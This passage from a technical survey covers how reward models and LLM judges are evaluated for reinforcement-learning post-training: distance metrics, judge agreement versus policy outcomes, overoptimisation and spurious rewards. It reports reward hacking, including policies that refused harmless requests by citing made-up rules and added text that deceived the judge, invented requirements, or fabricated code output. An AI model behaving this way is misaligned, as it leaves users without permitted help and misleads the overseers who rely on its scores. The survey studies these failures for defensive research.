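The EPIC distance also depends on which moves the developer includes. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one except near a rarely visited spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on data from random behaviour and almost 0 on data from an expert, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two, which reached the spot. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC may also test a learned reward on impossible moves, where the reward's values can be inaccurate.

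Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take account of what actually happens after each action. Suppose a push opens a door half the time. Paying 2 for an open door and 0 for a closed one is equivalent to paying 1 for every push, because the expected reward is the same. EPIC can treat these as different. One version of STARC uses the standard form

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

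where $S'$ is a situation that the action can lead to, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return of a fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random. STARC divides this form by its overall size and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, STARC's correlation with lost return was 0.856, against 0.778 for EPIC.

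In larger environments, developers have to estimate STARC from samples, and the noise accumulates. In a simulated robot-arm task, two equivalent rewards had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0, while opposite rewards were 1.71 apart. Skalse and colleagues argue that the estimates still rank rewards correctly. But in a later test on a simulated running task, a reward equivalent to the true one had a larger STARC distance from it than a reward with an extra, unwanted goal did.

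These distances need a trusted reward for comparison, which chatbot developers rarely have. Part of the idea still applies when a language model scores each answer once. Two reward models rank policies the same way if one equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus any amount that depends only on the prompt. A developer can therefore take the scores from the reward model and from a gold standard, subtract each set's average for each prompt, and correlate the results.

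### Testing the reward through behaviour

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose a "driver's test" for robots, a short set of questions that reveals whether a robot's goals match a person's. They define a policy $\pi'$ as aligned if, from every situation, its return under the person's reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible:

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } s$$

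The aim is to use as few questions as possible while keeping the chance of passing a misaligned robot, and the chance of failing an aligned one, below chosen limits.

Suppose a delivery robot sometimes has to choose between saving time and protecting vases. Its owner values each minute saved at 1 and each broken vase at −10, so the owner would break a vase to save 20 minutes but not to save 5. If a tester asks the robot about both cases and it gives the owner's answers, it must value saving time and treat a vase as worth between 5 and 20 minutes. The tester doesn't have to ask about saving 2 minutes, because the first two answers already imply that the robot wouldn't break a vase for that.

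The test covers only the choices that the robot will face. A robot that values a vase at 6 minutes would pass, but it would break one to save 8 minutes. Brown and colleagues' proof for exact alignment also requires a robot that acts rationally on a weighted sum of known features. A language-model judge has no such list of features, so the proof doesn't apply to it. It is still useful to test the judge on difficult cases near the boundary, such as a choice between a clear medical answer with a slightly wrong dose and a clumsy but safe one.

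Developers can also test whether a reward ranks whole policies correctly. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) use examples of good and bad behaviour to build a series of policies that gradually improves from bad to good. They estimate each policy's return under the reward and compare the resulting ranking with the known order, using Spearman's rank correlation. If a reward swaps the best two of five policies and ranks the rest correctly, the correlation is 0.9.

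On the simulated running task, the true reward and an equivalent shaped version both scored 0.99. Adding a small bonus for an unwanted goal lowered the score to 0.75, and a large bonus lowered it to 0.52. A random reward scored −0.93. The method doesn't need the true reward, but it assumes the good examples come from an expert. It can also miss reward hacking, because none of the policies in the series exploits the reward.

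For a chatbot, a developer could run a similar test by having the judge score answers from several models whose quality people have already ranked. The judge might pass by recognising the style of the stronger models, so the developer would need to vary style separately from quality.

### Training a fresh policy

The most direct test is to train a policy on the reward and measure the result with a gold standard. If the reward model was trained alongside a policy, that policy's success isn't enough evidence that the reward model works, because the reward may give good guidance only for the behaviour that this policy happened to show.

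In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested the finished reward model by freezing it and training a new policy on it from scratch. On the running task, they trained the original policy for between 1 million and 8 million steps while the reward model learned from comparisons of that policy's behaviour. With more training, the original policy did better but the new policies did worse. A likely reason is that the better policy produced mostly good behaviour, so the reward model had few examples of how to get from bad behaviour to good, which a new policy needs to learn.

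Gleave and colleagues found that a policy trained alongside a learned reward can score well even when a new policy trained on that reward scores badly. In a maze where a policy trained on the true reward scored −5.2, two policies trained alongside learned rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1. New policies trained on the same two learned rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7.

Averaging several reward models can make training less likely to produce a worse policy. In a small two-room environment, new policies trained on a single learned reward did much worse than the original policy almost as often as they did much better. With the average of five rewards, every new policy did at least as well as the original. McKinney and colleagues explain that averaging reduces mistakenly high scores in places the training data didn't cover.

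The length of the test matters too. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trained new policies on repaired rewards for traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. All three rewards produced near-optimal policies at first, but performance on the glucose task fell when training ran much longer than during the repair.

This test can be applied directly to language models, though it takes a lot of compute. The developer freezes the reward model, returns the policy to its starting checkpoint and trains it again, ideally for at least as long as the planned run. The test is especially useful for systems that update the judge or its rubrics during training.

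A successful training run doesn't prove that the reward is right everywhere. Suppose a user prefers clinic A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on this reward picks A, so the run succeeds. If A closes, the policy picks C, the user's last choice. A run can also fail because of the training algorithm even when the reward is good, so a failure doesn't prove that the reward is wrong.

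### What developers should report

Studies often leave out details that readers need to judge a verifier. In *Checking the Checkers*, published in October 2026, Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and proposed a reporting protocol:

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its identity, version, settings and coverage; whether it judges whole answers or parts; any limit on output length; the grader used for the final evaluation |
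| Verifier errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or $J$ with a margin of error, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or depend on content; tests with adversarial answers; the rate of invalid responses |
| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; the final and best checkpoints; success with one attempt and with several; variation between runs |
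| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone; benchmarks newer than the model's training data; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without labels | The accuracy of the rewards themselves, as well as of the labels the model guessed |
| Data and release | Checked reference answers; training examples from other models, filtered by true reward; published verdicts and code |

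The comparison runs help show whether an improvement came from the reward or from something else. In one study, random rewards raised a Qwen maths model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Testing several model families is therefore important, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

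Before training begins, a developer can check the reference answers, test the reward model on adversarial answers, and measure its error rates. Under the protocol, the developer measures the error rates again at the end of training because they can change a great deal. One verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model, but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

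## Does a judge that scores well in tests train a good policy?

A judge that scores well in tests may still train a bad policy, though one that scores badly is unlikely to train a good one. In the most careful comparison so far, two kinds of judge scored almost equally well in tests but trained very different policies.

### Similar judges, different policies

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies general requests, where no program can check the answer. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before giving a score from 0 to 9. The researchers used its scores for about 164,000 answers from other models to train smaller judges built from Qwen3 models.

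Some of the judges learned to give a score immediately. The others first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and scores. They then went through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer their score came to the gold standard's. This second stage mainly taught them to finish their output in the right format.

The researchers tested the judges on 738 new examples. They measured agreement with the gold standard using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. A 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.82, and an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.34. Before this training, the 14-billion-parameter model had scored 41.73.

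Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small language models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 with their own judge, but their scores from the gold standard rose at first and then fell. This happened with every size of judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although larger judges delayed the fall and led to a higher peak.

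With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. From these scores alone, reasoning would seem to have solved the problem.

### How the policies deceived the gold standard

The sudden rise came from a trick that Liu and colleagues found throughout the 100 outputs they read from a Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The policy refused harmless requests, such as one for an essay on good habits, by citing rules it had made up, then added text that misled the judge into approving of the refusal. The gold-standard judge already had instructions to give very low marks to answers written to manipulate the score. The researchers rewrote those instructions several times to target this trick, but the judge still missed it.

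The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark in which a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on the harder, more technical requests. The policies built from Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, so the deception doesn't always transfer to a new judge.

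The researchers repeated the experiment with judges that compare two answers. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard on 94.8% of test pairs, and the non-reasoning judge on 90.0%. As before, only the policy trained with the reasoning judge kept scoring well with the gold standard, and it did so by writing deceptive text. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder requests, nearly matching o3 on both. It had learned to invent extra requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as if the user had made them.

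### What made the difference

Liu and colleagues varied the judges' training to find out why policies trained with the reasoning judges scored so well with the gold standard. The table shows each judge's agreement in tests and how well the policies performed.

| Judge | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking remains |
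| 4B, reasoning, imitation then RL | 85.94 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then RL | 89.34 | Keep rising |
| 4B, reasoning, RL only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, RL only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, short reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.88 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 85.99 | Better than short, worse than full |

Test agreement poorly predicts the results in the last column. The judge with the highest agreement used rubrics written by the gold-standard judge, but policies trained with it still learned to exploit it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with the gold standard less often than either 14-billion-parameter judge, but its policies scored much higher. Its agreement rate was less than one point from that of a same-sized judge trained without the gold standard's reasoning, whose policies failed.

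Imitating the gold standard's reasoning therefore seems to matter most. An ordinary Qwen3 model that reasoned but had not been trained on the gold standard's judgements improved the policies only slightly. The length of the reasoning also mattered; the full version averaged 982 tokens.

The small judges probably learned the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so a policy that learned to fool a small judge could also fool the gold-standard one. If so, the experiment shows how to make a small judge resemble a large one, which is useful only if the large one is hard to fool. It doesn't show that reasoning judges train more helpful policies.

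### Other comparisons of tests and training

Other researchers have found the same mismatch in cases where no gold standard failed. *R-Align* (2026) compared two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that did about equally well on three preference benchmarks, and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Pan and colleagues cite similar results from 2024 for reward models of equal accuracy.

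Gupta and Joshi report several more cases in their review. The verifier xVerify classified answers far more accurately than a rule-based checker, but training with it improved the policy by only 0.8 points more. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on RewardBench, yet it trained better policies.

Large differences in accuracy seem to matter. In one study, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Between those figures, accuracy didn't determine whether the policy improved. The figures come from one set of judges and tasks, so developers shouldn't treat them as general thresholds. In another study, the policy's best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

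The choice of test can make the mismatch worse. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) measured reward models' accuracy on the policy's training prompts and on RewardBench 2. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much worse guide to which reward model would train the best policy, and it was negatively correlated with improvement. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for matching individual users' preferences, reports a stronger link with training results than other benchmarks have. Choosing better test prompts can therefore reduce the mismatch but not eliminate it.

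### Why a small test error can allow a large loss

The loss that matters after training is regret, which is how much less intended reward the policy earns than the best possible policy. Fluri and colleagues showed in 2024 that a reward model's low error on test data doesn't by itself guarantee low regret.

A short calculation shows why. Let $r$ be the intended reward for an answer $y$, $\hat r$ the judge's reward, and $D(y)$ the share of the test data made up of that answer. The test error is

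$$\varepsilon = \sum_y D(y)\,|\hat r(y) - r(y)|$$

Training replaces $D$ with the policy's own probabilities $\pi(y)$. If $C$ is the largest factor by which any answer is more common under the policy than in the test data, then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,|\hat r(y) - r(y)| \;\le\; C\varepsilon$$

Suppose a judge correctly scores every reply about taking warfarin with ibuprofen except one, which falsely claims that a new guideline has approved the combination. The judge gives that reply 1 when it deserves 0, and gives the best honest reply 0.9. If the false reply makes up one in 1,000 test examples, the test error is only 0.001. But the policy gets the highest reward by always writing the false reply. $C$ is then 1,000, the average error on the policy's replies is 1, and the regret is 0.9.

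If the false reply made up only one in 10,000 test examples, the test error would be ten times smaller, but the regret would be the same. A small enough error would guarantee a small regret if the test data covered every possible answer. But text allows so many possible answers that the required error would be far too small to achieve or measure. Gupta and Joshi mention a related 2017 result showing that wrong rewards in a few situations can cause nearly the worst possible regret.

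A KL penalty discourages the policy from making rare answers common, so in theory it should help. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths of penalty with their 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and the policy exploited the judge at all four. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, but would also have left the policy less room to improve.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

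A reward that ranks every answer correctly can still be poor for training, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while the policy update also depends on the size of the gap.

Suppose a policy writes one of two replies, and writes the better one with probability $p$. The rewards are $r_1$ for the better reply and $r_2$ for the worse one. If the model sets $p$ through a single logit $\theta$, the slope of the expected reward is

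$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\left[p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_2\right] = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

and the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)^2$. With $p = 0.5$, a gap of 1 between the rewards gives a slope of 0.25, while a gap of 0.01 gives 0.0025. Both rewards are 100% accurate, but the first produces an update a hundred times as large. The slope is also small if the policy almost never writes the better reply. With $p = 0.001$, even a gap of 1 gives a slope of only about 0.001.

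Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general lower bound on training time. As the variance of the reward across the policy's answers falls, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as that variance to the power $-1/3$. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. The variance depends on which answers the policy tends to write, so the best reward model for one policy may be a bad choice for another.

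In their main experiment, the researchers used a separate reward model as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and from other models. They also made a copy of the gold standard that kept its ranking but brought the scores closer together. All the rewards were on the same overall scale. The table shows three of the five trained models, the gold standard, and its copy.

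| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on other models' answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| Gold standard | 0.256 | 100 | 100 |
| Compressed gold standard | 0.111 | 100 | 100 |

The compressed copy improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the trained reward models raised the gold-standard score faster than training on the gold standard itself. This advantage was temporary, and with longer training on a proxy, the gold-standard score levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

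After one pass, improvement in the gold-standard score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, which included a perfectly accurate reward designed to improve the policy slowly. The average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation with improvement, at 0.94.

High reward variance doesn't help either if the reward model is inaccurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own reward, but this didn't lead to a higher gold-standard score.

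The proof covers plain policy-gradient training, and the main experiments used a method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO does, so even small gaps between scores produce full-sized updates, whether or not those gaps reflect real differences between answers. This scaling can't help if the policy never writes the better answer.

### Gains from random rewards

A policy's benchmark score can go up even when the reward contains no information, so training a policy and checking its score is not a safer alternative to testing the judge. In the experiment mentioned earlier, from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Qwen maths model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. It gained 24.1 points when rewarded for matching known wrong labels, and 13.8 when rewarded for any answer in the right format.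 Other model families gained little from random rewards.

On AIME 2025, a contest written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

A random reward gives good and bad answers the same advantage on average, so the improvement must come from something else. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the limit applies. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so clipping never restricts an increase. Random updates may therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

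This model often wrote Python code while solving a problem, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training on spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the model had memorised the benchmark. When they showed it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark released later, it completed none. When they trained it on newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement and random ones didn't. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account by identifying particular layers of the network where the model switches from reasoning to recall.

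Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. When they turned clipping off, random rewards often still improved the Qwen model. Random rewards also improved a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's reasoning, raising its MATH-500 score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before training became unstable. They conclude that random rewards benefit strong models whether or not the models have memorised the test.

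Their evidence against clipping is good, but their evidence against memorisation is weaker, because they report that the models used to make this Llama version also showed signs of having seen MATH-500. Their theory doesn't fully explain the gains either. It measures how much of the useful signal random rewards destroy, and under its formula the average loss equals the whole signal. The theory can explain why training is less erratic for a strong model, but not why the model improves.

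Some of the reported gain may not be real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported starting scores well below those in official or standardised evaluations. A review of *Spurious Rewards* on the research blog of Graphcore, a chip company, gives the paper's starting score as 49.4% and the higher one as 64.3%. If the higher score is right and the final scores are accurate, random rewards added about 6.5 points and correct ones about 14. Training may have taught the model little more than to put its answers in the expected format.

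The cause remains disputed, but none of these explanations depends on the random reward identifying right answers. A developer who used a poor judge instead of the random reward could see the same rise and wrongly credit the judge.

### What test accuracy is still good for

Accuracy is most informative when the judge only chooses among finished answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N selection, where only the ranking matters. An imperfect one is riskier to use as N grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an answer that it wrongly ranks first.

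A test can rule out judges that are clearly too inaccurate to use for training. Among the rest, a more accurate reward usually leads to less reward hacking. Razin and colleagues also found that policies trained with accurate rewards typically stayed closer to their starting point when reaching a given gold-standard score.

These benefits depend on testing the judge on the policy's own answers. In their experiments, reward models that did well on other models' answers but badly on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on the policy's answers to the training prompts, and check how widely its scores for those answers vary. A short training run with each of the best candidates can then show which one helps this policy.

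A short run can also end too early to reveal a problem. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the gold-standard scores began to rise rapidly only after at least 700 steps. People discovered the deception by reading outputs that both the training judge and the gold standard had scored highly.

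## How does the reward drift from what was intended?

A judge can be accurate at the start of training and misleading by the end, even if nobody changes it. The policy may learn to trigger one particular mistake by the judge, or become so capable that the judge no longer notices the policy's errors. A judge that applies its rubric correctly can also mislead if the rubric leaves out something important.

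### Optimising too far

Suppose a judge scores 100 equally good answers, with a small random error in each score. The answer with the highest score is the one whose error raised its score most, so the score overstates its quality. Picking the top scorer from 1,000 answers makes the overstatement larger. If the answers differ in quality, a useful judge will still pick better ones at first. With enough optimisation, though, the answers can get worse while their scores keep rising. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as this stage, in which more proxy reward means less true reward.

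*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this drift develops. Human ratings were too expensive for thousands of measurements, so a 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard. The researchers used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller scalar reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked the gold-standard score, which rose and then fell.

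The curves depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the change in the gold-standard score is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly errors reduce it. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, the score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, for example, it peaks at a KL divergence of 20 with a gain of 1.8, and the gain is back to zero at a KL divergence of 148. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves the peak to a KL divergence of 106 and raises the peak gain to 3.1.

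Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so developers could optimise against them for longer. The policy's size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

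The same rise and fall appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods such as DPO, which train a policy directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

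The gold standard in the experiments by Gao and colleagues was itself a reward model, so their curves show only how far the small models drifted from the large one. Any gap between the large model and what people wanted would add to that drift.

### When errors only slow progress

Random errors don't necessarily make the answers worse. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, work through a simple case in which the score $P$ and the true quality $G$ are jointly Gaussian, meaning that both follow bell curves and are linearly related. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. Quality then splits into a part that the score reveals and a part that it doesn't:

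$$G = \rho P + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z$$

The hidden part, $Z$, is independent of the score, so picking the answer with the highest score leaves it at 0 on average. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{\text{chosen}}] = \rho\, \mathbb{E}[\max P]$$

The highest of 16 scores averages 1.77, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. If scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, the chosen answer's quality averages 0.88 and 1.62, respectively. The gain is exactly half what a perfect judge would give, and it never declines as the number of answers grows. A simulation with 4,096 answers gave 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain. But the imperfect judge would need about 3,000 answers to match a perfect judge choosing among 16.

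Gao and colleagues reached the same conclusion for normally distributed noise, and argued that the decline in their experiments must have another cause. They mainly blamed answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding extra length well after it has stopped helping.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested judges on tasks where running a program reveals its true quality. In a language with six instructions, a learned judge's choices improved until it had about 512 programs to choose from, then got worse. With 2,048 programs, the chosen one scored 0.10 on average, hardly better than the 0.08 for a random pick. Choosing by running the programs gave 0.83. In a richer language, the judge's choices levelled off instead of getting worse.

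Correlation did not predict these results well. In the richer language, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the quality that a perfect judge would have with 4,096 programs. Language-model judges with a correlation of 0.12 achieved 74% with 32 programs. Selection depends on whether the judge is right about the few answers at the top, and a correlation over all the answers barely measures that.

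### Rare but enormous errors

A decline requires errors that the Gaussian case excludes, such as heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty may give no protection when errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the starting policy writes an answer that the reward model overrates by $t$ or more with probability $1/t^3$. A new policy writes such answers with probability $10/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. Its expected reward rises by about 10, because $10/t \times t = 10$. The table compares the KL divergence this change requires with the KL divergence required when the original probability is $e^{-t}$, a light tail.

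| Size of the error $t$ | Share of answers affected | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy can get extra reward with almost no penalty by writing a few answers that the reward model greatly overrates. Nearly all its other answers stay the same, so users gain nothing. But Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty lets quality grow without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

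They looked for heavy tails in two scalar reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for text that the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, would overrate. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have raised the expected reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13. But they warn that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

A bounded reward also rules out this problem, and most judges give bounded scores, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 9. So the bigger danger for generative reward models is a modest error that the policy can repeat in every answer.

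### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to cause an error that depends on what it writes, but not a random one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds. They trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo 3 model with 7 billion to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because the answers could be checked exactly, they could add faults to the checker and still measure true accuracy. Without faults, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

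| Fault added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects right answers written in English | A longer delay before accuracy improves |
| Accepts wrong answers that are numerically close | Accuracy levels off early |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | Accuracy levels off early |
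| Accepts any answer containing a certain word associated with code | Accuracy collapses |

False negatives did surprisingly little lasting damage. The checker that rejected English at first rejected almost every right answer, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified. Both models still had to get the sum right to earn reward.

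False positives let the policy earn reward without answering correctly. A checker that accepted answers that were close enough was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. Almost every answer in a group then earned a reward of 1, so GRPO's advantages were zero and the policy stopped learning.

The two trigger words led to different results because each came with a different habit. With the polite word, the policy added a friendly opening and then usually did the sum correctly. With the word associated with code, it wrote a program that it couldn't run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi quote final accuracies of 64.3% with the polite word and 0.6% with the other, compared with 85.6% with an unmodified checker.

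Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of answers that contain a pattern $t$, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage that answer $y$ would get from a perfect checker:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

Suppose four of eight answers are right. A perfect checker would then give each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. $C$ is +0.33 if the pattern appears in two right answers and one wrong one, and −0.33 if it appears in one right answer and two wrong ones.

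In tests with many three-token patterns, patterns with a negative $C$ that were common at the start led to collapse. Common patterns with a positive $C$ usually made accuracy level off. Rare patterns with a positive $C$ could spread along with good answers, and rare patterns with a negative $C$ tended to die out before doing any harm.

The initial error rate is therefore a poor predictor of the outcome. In one test, the researchers halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted, keeping only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the results worse, especially for OLMo. A likely reason is that the policy learned from the one-sided range to aim too high or too low.

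A policy gains the most from a trigger on hard tasks. If an answer with the trigger always earns 1, and an answer without it earns 1 with probability $p$, the trigger adds $1-p$ to the expected reward. That is 0.8 for a policy that is right 20% of the time and 0.1 for one that is right 90% of the time.

Real judges have faults similar to these artificial ones. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model judges could accept trivial outputs that contained no answer. Whether a policy discovers such a fault depends partly on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed on maths problems. In another experiment, Wang, Hao and colleagues planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps, and never exploited the other two.

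The policy's earlier training matters too. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models on examples, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

### Mistakes that become harder to spot

A reward can also drift even if the policy doesn't exploit it. As the policy improves, it stops making obvious mistakes, and the mistakes that remain are the ones the judge is worst at finding.

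Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Variation in Verification* with 15 language models, each of which solved problems and judged the other models' solutions without reference answers. The rejection rates mentioned earlier come from the maths tests, where Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held for nearly every judge, and also for questions of knowledge and logic.

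Weak models often contradict themselves or make visible slips. Strong models more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, producing a well-organised solution with a wrong answer. When another language model checked the solutions for surface-level errors, it found fewer in those from stronger models.

If the judge accepts 90% of right answers throughout, Youden's index $J$, which measures how well the reward separates right answers from wrong ones, would fall from $0.90 - 0.32 = 0.58$ to $0.90 - 0.83 = 0.07$. The learning signal would then be about eight times weaker for the stronger policy.

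However, Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one through training. Llama and Qwen also differ in style, and the judge might be more lenient with a model from its own family. Gupta and Joshi do report some evidence from training itself, where Cui and colleagues saw a reward model for reasoning steps lose accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. Gupta and Joshi consider this effect only a hypothesis for verifiers that have a reference answer.

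A stronger judge may not help much. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the models writing the solutions got stronger, because both judges missed the same kind of error. Judges also rejected more right answers on hard problems, partly because the judges' own solutions, which they used for comparison, were more often wrong. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Current judges would catch more of these errors, but current policies also make subtler ones.

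### Measuring exploitation of a rubric judge

A policy's rubric scores can rise because its answers have improved or because it has learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes by grading the same answers with the same rubrics but better judges.

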